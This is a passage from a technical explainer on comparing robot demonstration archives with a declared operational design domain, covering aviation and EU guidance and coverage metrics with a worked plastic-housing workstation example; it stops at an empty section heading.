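# Checking whether robot training data covers the operational design domain before a learned policy controls hardware

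## What is being compared, and why before the policy moves hardware?

A learned robot policy is a trained model that turns sensor readings, and often an instruction in words, into commands for a robot. It learns from recordings, mostly of people doing the task, and is then used in a place such as a warehouse or a kitchen, under conditions that its developers have declared in advance. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD). Comparing the recordings with the ODD shows only whether the training data contains enough examples of each condition under which the policy may have to work.

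### The policy and its recordings

A conventional factory robot follows motions that an engineer wrote out, whereas a policy trained by behaviour cloning learns to reproduce the actions that people took in recorded demonstrations. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the usual way of recording them, teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task with hand controls while a computer stores the robot's state and camera images. For each instant of the recording, the model receives the state and images and predicts the next action, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the gap between that prediction and what the person did. The procedure therefore supplies no correct action for a situation that no operator recorded.

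An episode is one recorded attempt at a task, from start to finish, and the demonstration archive is the set of stored episodes with their labels. Each episode needs a rule for when it ends. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), a testbed for humanoid robots that walk and handle objects, simulated episodes end automatically once preset success conditions hold, while on the physical robot the operator ends the episode when they judge the task complete. A success label in the physical recordings therefore depends on the operator's judgement.

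For example, *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes policies trained on ABC-130K, a public archive of recordings from stations with two robot arms. Each policy takes three small camera images and 14 numbers that describe the arms' joint state. It outputs the next 30 target positions for the joints, which cover one second of movement at 30 commands a second.

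XDOF's download page, *ABC-130k*, lists what an episode file holds: joint positions and commands for each arm, the opening of each gripper, one video stream per camera, the camera calibration and the name of the task. About a third of the episodes also carry labels for the steps within the task. The list has no channel for force or touch. Some other archives do record contact. Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* describes one, RH20T, which has more than 110,000 robot sequences with force and torque readings, sound and touch. A team can compare only what the files contain or what it can work out from them. If the declaration limits how hard the robot may grip, and the archive holds only video and joint positions, counting recordings won't show whether they stay within the limit.

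### The declared domain

The idea of an ODD comes from automated driving. It entered US federal guidance with the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) from NHTSA, the national road-safety agency. The AVSC, an industry consortium, counts this as the first published US guidance on automated vehicles. NHTSA's fact sheet, *Accelerating the Next Revolution in Roadway Safety*, lists the ODD first among 15 points that a manufacturer should document, and describes it as how and where the vehicle should operate. According to the National Law Review, this meant road types, geographic areas, a speed range and environmental conditions, with a plain-language summary in the owner's manual.

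*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) distinguishes the operational domain, which is all the surroundings that vehicles may meet, from the ODD, which is the part for which engineers designed one particular system. Shakeri's example is a vehicle that may drive only on motorways closed to pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. Since the ODD belongs to one system, it changes whenever the sensors or the design change. The same applies to robots, so an arm with a new gripper needs a new ODD declaration and another comparison with the archive.

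For a two-armed kitchen robot, the declared operational design domain might allow ceramic mugs and wine glasses of up to 400 grams, on a dry table, under indoor lighting, with nobody within reach of the arms. Each of these conditions must be defined as a parameter with stated ranges before anyone can count how many recordings fall within them.

### Three checks against one declaration

"Covering the ODD" can refer to three different checks. The data check compares the archive with the declaration, for example to see whether the recordings include wine glasses. The test check compares the declaration with the trials that engineers ran on the finished policy, to see whether anyone tried it on wine glasses and how many times. The runtime check determines, while the robot is working, whether the object now in front of the camera, in this light, falls within what the declaration allows.

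A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. ABC-130K spans 195 tasks. Allshire and colleagues trained general policies on it and tested them on three tasks with 50 physical trials each, then tested a handful of more delicate tasks after further training. That is a fine way to test, but the number of tasks in the archive is not evidence of how widely the policies were tested.

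A separate literature covers the runtime check. Shakeri notes that a car monitors its ODD so that the system can decide when to make a minimal-risk manoeuvre or hand control back to the driver. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) treat runtime monitoring as essential because developers generally cannot identify in advance everything in a robot's surroundings that will affect it. They also point out that a robot must always do something, even when a monitor raises an alarm, so the monitor needs a fallback.

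The runtime check is not a reliable substitute for the data check. Suppose the kitchen robot's training data includes no wine glasses, but its declared domain allows them. A monitor that checks only whether the robot is within that domain will let it pick one up, even though the policy has no relevant training data. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs might catch the problem, but only once the glass is in front of a moving arm.

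### Coverage and representativeness

Coverage is the share of the declared domain for which the archive holds enough recordings, by a stated rule. Representativeness is how closely the proportions in the archive match those that the robot will meet in operation. Take a robot that will handle mugs in 98% of its jobs and wine glasses in 2%, and a rule that asks for at least 50 episodes of each:

- 980 episodes with mugs and 20 with glasses: perfectly representative, but coverage is only one half.
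- 500 episodes with mugs and 500 with glasses: coverage is complete, but glasses appear 25 times as often as they will in use.

A team needs data with proportions like those in service to estimate the average failure rate there, and it needs coverage for assurance about the rare glass. Sinha and colleagues note that a model can do badly on rare inputs because a finite set of examples contains too few of them. This can happen even without distribution shift, the difference between training and operating conditions that people tend to blame when a model fails. The first archive above, for example, matches operation exactly but may still leave the policy poor at handling glasses.

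Both measures also depend on which recordings one counts. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026) describes a policy fine-tuned to sort Lego bricks using 500 of the 4,458 ABC-130K episodes for that task. Another policy, for putting earbuds in their case, was fine-tuned on 244 of the 2,095 episodes for its task and 38 new ones. A coverage figure for the full set of Lego episodes would mostly describe recordings that the fine-tuning did not use. Sampling can also change the proportions. The training scheme of *MM-ABC* (2026), a policy for robots that drive around and handle objects, balances how much each source contributes, so the mix of data used in training differs from the mix stored on disk.

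Fine-tuned policies are harder to check because the base model also had training data. Allshire and colleagues observe that developers of leading systems often keep such data proprietary, in which case an outside team can run the comparison only on the data it holds.

### Why hours of data do not answer the question

Developers usually advertise a dataset by its length. Allshire and colleagues report that ABC-130K contains 134,806 episodes totaling 3,553 hours, or about a minute and a half per episode. The download page lists slightly fewer episodes and slightly more hours. In September 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI called ABC-130K the largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks.

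Much larger totals are reported for other kinds of data. *RxBrain* (2026) draws on a collection of over 13,000 hours of people working with handheld grippers. In November 2026 NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of human demonstrations, with video and tracking of the head and hands. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, points out that video of human hands lacks the joint torques, touch signals and motor limits of any particular robot. Generalist AI, the company behind *GEN-1*, claims half a million hours of real-world data, and Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that a key part of its approach is human activity captured with wearable devices. Such recordings may teach a policy a great deal about objects and tasks, but they cannot show whether the archive covers the joint positions of a given arm unless someone first converts the motion to that arm.

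Even for robot recordings, total hours don't show what the robot was doing. MM-ABC reports an audit of a 5,166-hour corpus in which about 61% of the data came from robots capable of mobile manipulation. Only 26.6% of the corpus both retained the commands for the mobile base and showed the base moving appreciably. A team that needed data on driving while handling objects, and counted hours by robot type, would have overestimated how much it had by more than a factor of two.

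Narrow settings produce the same illusion. The robot data in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) totals 531.7 hours across four household settings. Three involve folding or laundry, and the fourth is a living room with a sofa. If the declared domain included kitchens, another 500 hours at the folding station would not improve coverage of them. In LocoManiLab's 51 hours of simulated episodes, the movable objects start within 2 cm of their nominal places and the robot within 5 cm, so the data covers only a small range of starting positions.

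The hours are also spread unevenly across tasks. ABC-130K has 4,458 episodes of Lego sorting, more than six times its average of about 690 per task. Humaid's *EgoViz-120* (2026), a set of first-person recordings of people at work, comes with a note that floor mopping makes up 47% of its hours and that all the data reflects a single region.

A more direct test holds the amount of data fixed. *FieldGen* (2025) compared policies trained on equal-sized datasets with different spatial coverage, then varied the position of the target object. Both types of policy scored 0% when trained on the dataset that covered 9.04% of the space. The datasets came from different collection strategies, so coverage may not have been the only difference, but size cannot explain the failure. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) also separates coverage from dataset size, by counting distinct links between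 states in the demonstrations at a given data budget.

### Why the comparison comes first

The data check runs on stored files and needs no robot. Most of the work is labelling whatever the recordings do not already state. Physical testing takes far more effort. To find out whether simulation predicts real performance, Allshire and colleagues tested 12 versions of their policies on three tasks, with 50 trials per version on each task, for a total of 1,800 runs on real hardware.

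Other desk checks are useful, but they do not measure coverage. The same group found that two of them, the training loss and the error in predicted actions on held-out recordings, fall as real-world performance rises, but says these figures cannot reliably predict success rates or reveal how a policy fails. If the archive lacks wine glasses, a coverage table shows an empty row for them, while an average error does not reveal the gap.

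An empty row shows the team which recordings to make next. This can save considerable time, because every hour of teleoperation ties up a robot and a person, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the resulting data ends up useful for training. At this stage, the comparison finds only coarse gaps. When a policy of Allshire and colleagues reached only 24% on folding a cardboard box after ten extra hours of demonstrations, the team let the robot try, took over where it struggled, and recorded the corrections. A list of declared conditions would not have identified those moments, because they depend on how small errors build up over an episode. But the comparison can find a coarse gap, such as having no recordings of a wine glass, without using robot time.

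The remaining reason is that developers can correct a wrong prediction on a stored file and run it again, but they can't undo a broken glass or a blow to a person by updating the policy. They should therefore gather the evidence that takes the least effort before the first powered movement, when fixing a gap in the data still takes only a recording session.

A good policy may succeed at something absent from its data, so an empty row need not mean failure. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that practised sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, on five minutes of demonstrations. When handed a dustpan instead, it lifted the block and tipped it in. This impressive result counts against treating every gap as a prohibition, but it is weak ground for a release, because the company's average success rate after such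 brief training was 83%, on simple and short tasks. The developers also had to check the data to support their claim that the behaviour was new. They searched the language descriptions of 1,891,392 recorded scenes for the nearest match, and could say only that, to the best of their knowledge, the data contained no dustpan used in that way.

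## What has to be declared, and what do standards ask of the data?

Someone must declare the rows of a coverage table before the table can show gaps in the data. A usable declaration names quantities that a person or a program can read from a recording. "Indoor lighting" is too vague, because two engineers could watch the same recording and disagree about whether it qualifies.

### Parameters and ranges

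Engineers who work on automated driving usually build the domain out of driving scenarios. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, start from the data instead, which makes their method easier to apply to an archive of recordings. They describe a domain by its parameters, the admissible range of each and, where relevant, how often the values occur over a given period. They sort the parameters into three groups:

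- Environmental parameters lie outside the product. For an aircraft these include wind, temperature and dust, or the brightness and blur of a camera picture.
- Operational parameters lie inside it, such as altitude, airspeed, and the angles of pitch and roll.
- System health parameters state whether the system has to work only when every part functions, or also with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface.

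On a robot arm, the environmental group would include the objects, their surfaces and positions, the light, and any people nearby. The operational group would include joint angles, speeds, the weight in the gripper, and the forces at the tool. The health group, which is easy to overlook, would include worn finger pads, a camera that has shifted on its mount, or a failed force sensor. If operators made every recording with fresh finger pads, the recordings contain no evidence about worn ones, so the declaration should either exclude worn pads by setting a replacement interval or list pad wear as a parameter with its own ranges.

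### A declaration for one workstation

Consider an invented workstation where an arm picks up plastic housings and presses them into a fixture. Its declaration has five parameters with more than one permitted value:

| Parameter | Group | Permitted values | How the team reads it from a recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing type | Environmental | Thin, standard, reinforced | Part number in the job log |
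| Part position | Environmental | 0–5, 5–10, 10–15 or 15–20 mm from the nominal spot | Camera measurement before the grasp |
| Light at the fixture | Environmental | 100–300, 300–600, 600–1,000 or 1,000–1,500 lux | Light meter reading at the start |
| Peak insertion force | Operational | 5–15, 15–25 or 25–40 newtons (N) | Highest reading of the wrist sensor in the pressing direction |
| Part surface | Environmental | Dry, oily | Operator's label |

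The arm, gripper and sensors must also be in normal working order, a sixth condition with only one permitted value. The five parameters in the table give 288 combinations in theory.

Some of those combinations should never occur. The thin housing never needs more than 25 N, so no correct insertion combines it with the top force range. Kaakai and colleagues note that, more generally, the real domain is often only a subset of the region defined by the separate ranges. The declaration should state such exclusions. Otherwise, the team will look for recordings that should not be made.

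Adjacent ranges share a boundary, so the team needs a rule for which range includes a reading of exactly 25 N. If each range includes its upper end, a thin housing that needs exactly 25 N falls in the middle range, and the exclusion holds. If each range includes its lower end instead, the same housing falls in the next range up, a combination listed as impossible in the declaration.

Unit errors can do more damage. Kaakai and colleagues describe a data point recorded at 20,000 feet that a scaling error changes to 2,000 feet, so that it appears to lie inside the take-off domain. They warn that such errors are difficult to tell apart from good data. The same could happen at the workstation if one of its force sensors logged in pounds-force. A press of 35.6 N would appear in the file as 8 and would be counted in the lowest force range instead of the highest.

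The declaration needs expected frequencies as well as ranges. Suppose the factory expects 20% of its parts to be thin housings and 5% of all parts to be oily. If oil is equally likely on every type of part, 1% of all parts will be oily thin housings. But if the oil comes only from the moulding machine that makes thin housings, every oily part will be a thin housing, and the figure will be 5%. Both cases fit the same two expected frequencies, so the team also has to record how oil depends on part type.

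A list of tasks cannot replace a declaration like this. An outsider can learn from the task names in ABC-130K what people recorded, but not the lighting, force or wear under which a policy may run. For buyers to check coverage, the maker of a robot policy would have to publish the permitted ranges with the number of recordings in each, and explain how it measured both.

### Domains inside domains

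The operating conditions for a whole robot can be wider than those for its trained model. Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and airspeed at which an aircraft must work properly. They give airspeed as a Mach number, the ratio of true airspeed to the local speed of sound.

In their example, engineers assign part of the take-off phase to a component that uses machine learning. The component contains one or more models and the processing that prepares their inputs and handles their outputs. The component's domain runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. There is too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so the engineers restrict the model to sea level and above. The model's domain therefore lies inside the component's, which lies inside the aircraft's.

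The aircraft still has to take off from low-lying airports. Kaakai and colleagues therefore require that the model receive no inputs that are inside the component's domain but outside the model's own. Another part of the component must detect and handle those inputs.

A team with no recordings of oily housings could likewise keep oily parts in the workstation's declaration but restrict the policy to dry ones. The component around the policy would then have to detect oil before the arm moves and pass the part to a conventional program or a person. Narrowing the model's domain is a legitimate way to close a gap, but it raises coverage without any new recordings, so anyone who reads the coverage figure needs to know which domain it refers to.

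Kaakai and colleagues also allow a model's domain to be larger than the system's, to make the model more robust. For the housings, this might mean recording parts up to 25 mm from the nominal spot even though the tray holds them within 20 mm.

Sometimes the declared domain is too small. In the flight example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the actual operating domain extends to Mach 0.5. The developer must either exclude those aircraft or correct the declaration. A factory would face the same decision if a new supplier's reinforced housings needed 45 N.

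### Edge cases and corner cases

Kaakai and colleagues define an edge case as a data point at which exactly one parameter has its highest or lowest permitted value, which is narrower than the term's frequent use for anything strange. Their corner case is best read as a data point with two or more parameters at an extreme. Their formal definition requires only "at least one" extreme value, which would make every edge case a corner case too, but they call the categories disjoint, and their worked examples of corner cases have two parameters at an extreme.

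Whether a point is an edge case depends on the domain. Sea level at Mach 0.1 is an edge case for the take-off model, whose domain stops at sea level, but an ordinary point for the component, whose domain extends below sea level. Sea level at Mach 0.4 is a corner case for the model but only an edge case for the component.

At the workstation, a part 20 mm from its spot in medium light, with a medium force, is an edge case because only its position is at a limit. At 100 lux, the same part is a corner case because the light is also at a limit. Housing type and surface have no highest or lowest value, so they cannot produce edge cases, although each combination of them has its own set of edge cases. An edge case can also be easy. A part exactly on its nominal spot is at the minimum of the position range and is probably the easiest for the arm to pick up.

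Edges and corners should be listed separately because data can fall within a range without including examples near its limits. Fifty recordings at 26 N are all within a range of 25 to 40 N, but they give the policy no example near 40 N. Kaakai and colleagues expect a model to generalise from ordinary training data to ordinary data it has not seen. They also require correct behaviour on edge cases and on corner cases that can really occur.

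Some corners cannot occur. Kaakai and colleagues rule out Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, a corner of the take-off ranges, because no runway exists at that height. The arm can, however, press the thin housing at 40 N, and may crack it. No one needs to demonstrate this combination, but the workstation needs a force limit to prevent it. If the archive already contains such a press, the team should remove it from the training set. Kaakai and colleagues ask developers to exclude data outside the intended function, and a policy trained by behaviour cloning could otherwise learn to repeat the press.

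### What aviation guidance asks of training data

Aviation has the most detailed guidance on comparing data with a declared domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes the ODD as a key part of the developer's argument, because it guides how the developer selects, collects and prepares the data. Its learning assurance framework comes from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sets numbered objectives and suggests ways to meet them.

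Under objective DM-01, the developer should collect data in accordance with the ODD. Under DM-07, the developer must verify that data, including its completeness. EASA suggests, as one method, dividing the domain into multi-dimensional boxes, with one dimension for each operating parameter, and counting the data points in each box. The number of divisions for each parameter depends on the precision required. EASA's description of this method includes no minimum count, and EASA notes that assessing completeness takes several methods, case by case, and usually a great deal of expert judgement.

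DM-07 also covers representativeness. For simple parameters such as time of day or image brightness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests of whether the data follows the expected distribution. It warns that such parameters may describe images too shallowly, since nobody can codify every possible background. The same problem applies to a robot's camera. The light reading at the fixture may match the declaration even though the bench behind it is unlike anything in the training data.

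Two later objectives discuss coverage in testing, though they are easy to misread as coverage rules for training data. DM-08 asks the developer to reassess the ODD and to check the training, validation and test sets against the data requirements, but EASA's mention of whole-ODD coverage there refers to the test set. LM-16 calls for an evaluation of the trained model that covers all pairs of ODD parameters. This is a verification requirement, so pair coverage in the training archive would not satisfy it. A robot team has good reason to require pair coverage in its recordings too, but that would be the team's own rule and should not be attributed to LM-16.

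EASA also asks, in objective LM-04, for a limit on how far performance in use could fall below performance in training. Statistical learning theory offers formulas for this, and one that EASA quotes limits the gap to:

√[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, d is a measure of the model family's complexity (its VC dimension), and δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails. More data lowers the result and more complexity raises it. With the 134,806 episodes of ABC-130K as n, a δ of 5%, and a d of 10,000, which is tiny for a modern neural network, the error rate in use could exceed the training error by up to 49 percentage points. That limit is too loose to be reassuring. The formula also assumes that examples are independent and that answers are either right or wrong, whereas a robot policy produces a stream of joint commands.

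EASA concedes that for large models such limits are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data. As an alternative, it points to limits calculated from a large separate test set. A team therefore cannot work out from theory how many recordings of each condition are enough.

EASA relies more on testing when the model is bought finished from someone else. It drops the objective of dividing data into training, validation and test sets, and asks the buyer for a verified test set instead. It also asks for an assessment of whether the model's original ODD is compatible with the new one. The buyer may rely on the seller's documentation for several training objectives if it is good enough. This is a useful precedent for teams that fine-tune a policy without being able to see its original recordings. They need tests across the declared domain for everything the base model learned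 earlier.

EASA also funded a research project, MLEAP, on whether completeness can be measured. Its final report is *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), by a consortium of Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, reviewed over 80 references and tried the most promising methods. None of the methods could isolate even a subset of those factors. All of them remain "fuzzy", in the consortium's word, and need rigorous expert analysis, and no single method was sufficient on its own.

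Counting can still be useful despite that finding. The consortium was encouraged by its results overall and found the methods useful for structuring an assessment. It recommends using the ODD to specify in advance what data to collect, then using the trained model's behaviour to find where the data needs adjusting. Its three use cases were transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones. None involves a machine that has to touch things, so the evidence on force and contact data is even weaker.

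The concept paper is guidance that EASA says is not yet definitive, and it covers only systems that assist people or work with them. A robot arm that acts on its own is closer to what EASA calls Level 3, or advanced automation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a new version from June 2026 extends the work to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. AVweb also reports that EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and had yet to respond to public comments on them by September 2026.

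### Guidance for robots and for AI in general

Guidance written specifically for robots is much shorter. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data* addresses robotics and autonomous systems, and sets the objective that training data be "sufficiently representative" of the operating environment and scenarios. It also calls for assurance that the data sufficiently covers all operating scenarios. This is closer to a direct requirement for coverage in the training archive than EASA's DM-08 and LM-16 are. But it gives no measure of coverage and no threshold, so two teams with very different archives could both claim to comply.

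York pairs coverage with a check for overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. Performance on test data should not be much worse than on training data. For the housing station, this check works only if the test recordings include the conditions that matter. A policy trained and tested on dry parts could do as well in testing as in training and still fail on oily ones.

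*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the Fraunhofer institute IAIS in Germany, sets out a more general procedure in a catalogue for developers and auditors. For each area of risk, the developer analyses the risk, sets objectives, chooses criteria for meeting them and documents the measures taken, including those for the data. The catalogue treats reliability in standard cases separately from robustness. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that quality criteria depend heavily on where and how people use the system.

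The procedure helps with the missing threshold because the team identifies the risk before deciding how much data it needs. At the workstation, the risk might be a cracked housing that leaves a sharp edge. The team would then set an acceptable rate of cracking, decide how many recordings near 25 N it needs for thin parts, and record why. The number would still be a judgement, but an auditor could question it.

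Car makers have their own documents, including ISO/PAS 8800 on AI safety in road vehicles. Kaakai and colleagues, writing while it was still in development, list it among automotive texts whose ODD definitions agree. They argue that aviation cannot simply adopt automotive guidance because its regulators, engineering practices and required rigour differ. Robot makers who borrow from cars or aircraft should expect a similar mismatch. For example, a published method for dividing up weather or airspeed offers little help in deciding which differences between two plastic surfaces matter.

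### What the law requires

Unlike the guidance above, which does not bind robot makers, the EU's AI Act is binding. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Developers must also take account of the setting where the system will work. The article does not define coverage as a percentage or set a minimum number of examples.

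Article 10 was due to apply directly to some AI in machinery until the European Union's recent *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that since the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery and are to apply through the Machinery Regulation instead. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the same arrangement for cars, civil aviation and railways, where the law relies on each sector's own rules to bring in the AI requirements.

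The dates that matter for a robot in the EU are therefore these:

- 20 January 2027: the Machinery Regulation starts to apply and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006.
- 2 December 2027: the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to listed uses such as employment and law enforcement, which would rarely include a robot that handles objects.
- 2 August 2028: the deadline for the European Commission to add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. On the same day, the high-risk rules start to apply to AI safety components in products that remain directly under the AI Act.

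EUROGIP notes that the delegated act must reflect the relevant requirements of the AI Act, so a data rule like Article 10 seems likely. The Commission has not yet adopted the wording that will determine how strict the rule is for robot makers. Aviation may give an early indication, because EASA presents its proposed regulation as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains Article 10.

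Even then, the rule may not apply to every learned policy. The high-risk category for products depends on whether the AI performs a safety function. Under Recital 7 of the Omnibus, the provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for automation or convenience don't qualify. On that reading, a camera system that stops the arm when a person approaches is a safety component, but the policy that presses the housings is not.

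That would be an odd result, because the policy moves the arm. McGinley (2026), in *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*, reads the change more narrowly. She says functions that merely assist users or optimise performance fall outside the category only if their failure creates no risk to health or safety. A policy that could drive an arm into somebody would fail that test. Recitals explain a law but lack the force of its articles, so a manufacturer would be unwise to treat the word "automation" in recital 7 as an exemption.

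The classification settles only part of the question. EUROGIP stresses that the Machinery Regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply in full, even though there are no harmonised standards on AI under it yet. Harmonised standards are technical standards that give a manufacturer a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that a product that follows them meets the legal requirements they cover. During the transition, manufacturers may use AI standards recognised under the AI Act for this purpose, where those standards cover the relevant requirements.

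Where no such standard exists, the maker still has to assess the risks. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advised in May that manufacturers should base the assessment on current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. After an accident, a manufacturer may therefore have to explain why it did not compare its recordings with the conditions it had declared, when York and EASA had both published voluntary guidance on doing so. A dated declaration that gives reasons for its ranges and for the number of recordings required in each would be part of the answer.

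## How is coverage calculated?

After declaring the operational design domain, the team calculates coverage mostly by counting. They divide each parameter into ranges, remove the combinations of ranges that should not occur, sort the recordings into the remaining combinations, and list the empty ones. Each step involves a choice that can greatly change the final percentage, even with the same recordings.

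### From ranges to a list of empty cells

A cell combines one value range from each declared parameter. The housing workstation has 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 288 cells in theory. Excluding thin housings from the top force range removes 1 × 4 × 4 × 1 × 2 = 32, which leaves 256 possible cells.

These numbers depend on how finely the team divides the parameters. If it split every position, light and force range in half, the same domain would have 2,048 possible cells, and an archive of 600 episodes could fill at most 29% of them. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes finer ranges for parameters that have more influence on safety. At the workstation, this supports using narrow force ranges around 25 N, the limit for thin housings. The team should set the ranges before it calculates coverage,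 because anyone who sets them afterwards can pick ranges that produce the score they want.

Removing a combination requires a reason from outside the archive. Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center distinguish between dependencies that follow from physical laws and those estimated from data. A physical law can prove that a combination is unreachable, but an estimate can show at most that it is rare, and the group would remove rare combinations only if the certifying authority agrees. They also warn against treating a correlation as a cause. Suppose that every oily housing in the factory's job log arrived in the morning, when the light is good. Oil and dim light would never appear together in the log, but nothing prevents them from occurring together, so deleting those cells would hide a real gap.

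The workstation's one exclusion rests on neither a physical law nor an estimate. "Possible" in this count means possible in a correct insertion.

Each episode should then fall into exactly one cell, so the workstation's declaration uses the peak force of each insertion. If the team counted every sensor reading instead, a single press that peaked at 30 N would pass through all three force ranges and fill three cells. An episode without a surface label belongs to no cell, and the team should report the number of such episodes instead of assuming that the parts were dry.

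Repetition is a less obvious problem. An operator who presses the same oily housing 20 times in a row, under the same lamp, produces 20 files but not 20 separate pieces of evidence. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a long survey of safety practice for robots and other physical AI, therefore count only independent episodes. For trials of a policy, they estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as:

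effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of trials, m the number in each session, and ρ the correlation between results within a session. In their example, 300 runs in 15 sessions of 20, with a correlation of 0.1, provide about as much information as 103 independent runs. The formula requires both successes and failures, so a team cannot apply it directly to demonstrations that all succeeded. The team can still count recording sessions as well as episodes, and be suspicious of a cell whose episodes were all recorded in one afternoon.

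The simplest score follows from these counts:

cell coverage = possible cells with at least one episode / possible cells

### One archive, four scores

Suppose the workstation's archive holds 600 episodes, and one episode is enough to cover a cell. The team also names 32 critical cells, in which a failure could cause serious harm. These are the cells with an oily part and a force of 25–40 N, because a part that slips under that load could fly out of the fixture. There is one for each combination of two housing types, four positions and four light ranges.

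| What the team counts | Possible | In the archive | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 100 | 94 | 94% |
| Cells | 256 | 128 | 50% |
| Critical cells | 32 | 6 | 19% |

The first three rows come from one formula. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define t-way combinatorial coverage as:

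CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Uᵗ is the set of all valid combinations of t parameter values, Dᵗ is the set of those that appear in the data D, and the vertical bars give the size of a set. The formula gives single-value coverage when t = 1, pair coverage when t = 2, and cell coverage when t = 5, the number of parameters at the workstation. The five parameters form 101 pairs of values, and excluding the pair of thin housing and top force leaves 100.

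The archive lacks six pairs. It has no oily parts in the dimmest or brightest light, or in the two outer position ranges (10–15 and 15–20 mm). It also has no presses of 25–40 N in those outer ranges.

The scores differ so much because one episode covers five single values and ten pairs, but only one cell. Four well-chosen episodes could cover all 16 single values. Covering every pair takes at least 16 episodes, since position and light alone form 16 pairs, and covering every cell takes at least 256. A dataset can therefore score 100% on single values with very few episodes, even if operators recorded oily parts only in the easiest conditions.

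A missing pair also leaves many cells empty. For example, 32 possible cells combine oil with the dimmest light. The six missing pairs account for 112 of the 128 empty cells and 24 of the 26 empty critical ones. The list of gaps is much easier to use if the team reports the six pairs and the 16 remaining cells instead of all 128 cells.

It also makes pair coverage easy to satisfy. Two more episodes would raise it to 100%. Both would press an oily standard housing with 30 N, one with the housing 12 mm from its nominal spot in the dimmest light and the other at 17 mm in the brightest light. Cell coverage would then be 130 of 256, still about half, and 24 of the 32 critical cells would remain empty.

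The argument for stopping at pairs of conditions comes from software testing. Cody and colleagues cite evidence that interactions among a limited number of components cause nearly all software failures, so testers can skip most of the larger combinations. This may not carry over to demonstrations, because a program has its rules for oil and dim light even if no test runs them together, while a cloned policy has only what it learned from the recordings. Pair coverage is a sensible minimum for an archive of this size, but the critical cells need a separate count.

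### Comparing the archive with other data

Counting against every valid combination has drawn a serious objection. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, report the criticism that most of the combinations in such a list never occur naturally. A low score may then mean only that the list is full of oddities. An alternative is to compare the archive with a second dataset, such as a log from the place where the robot will work. Set-difference coverage does this:

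SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ ∖ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

The numerator is the number of t-way combinations that appear in dataset T but not in dataset S. If T is the log and S is the archive, a value of 0 means the archive contains every combination in the log, and 1 means it contains none. Unlike in the other formulas, a low value is good.

Suppose that people still press the housings by hand, and that a week of their job log contains 90 pairs, three of which are missing from the archive. The set difference is 3/90, or 3.3%. If the team swaps the two datasets, the result is 7/94, or 7.4%, because seven of the archive's 94 pairs are missing from that week's log. The two results can differ far more in real data. Cody and colleagues compared upright images of handwritten digits with the same kind of images rotated by 90 degrees. They found that 28% of the feature pairs in the upright set were missing from the rotated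 set, but only 9% of those in the rotated set were missing from the upright set.

The direction of the comparison therefore has to match the question. Cody and Freeman measured how many training combinations were absent from the test data, because that version had tracked errors more closely in earlier work. A team that wants to know which combinations the robot may meet that were not in its training data needs the opposite direction, with the operating data as T. Even then, the comparison misses combinations that neither dataset contains. Three of the six missing pairs did not appear in that week's log, so the comparison would not count them, although they are inside the declared domain.

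### The collision-avoidance case

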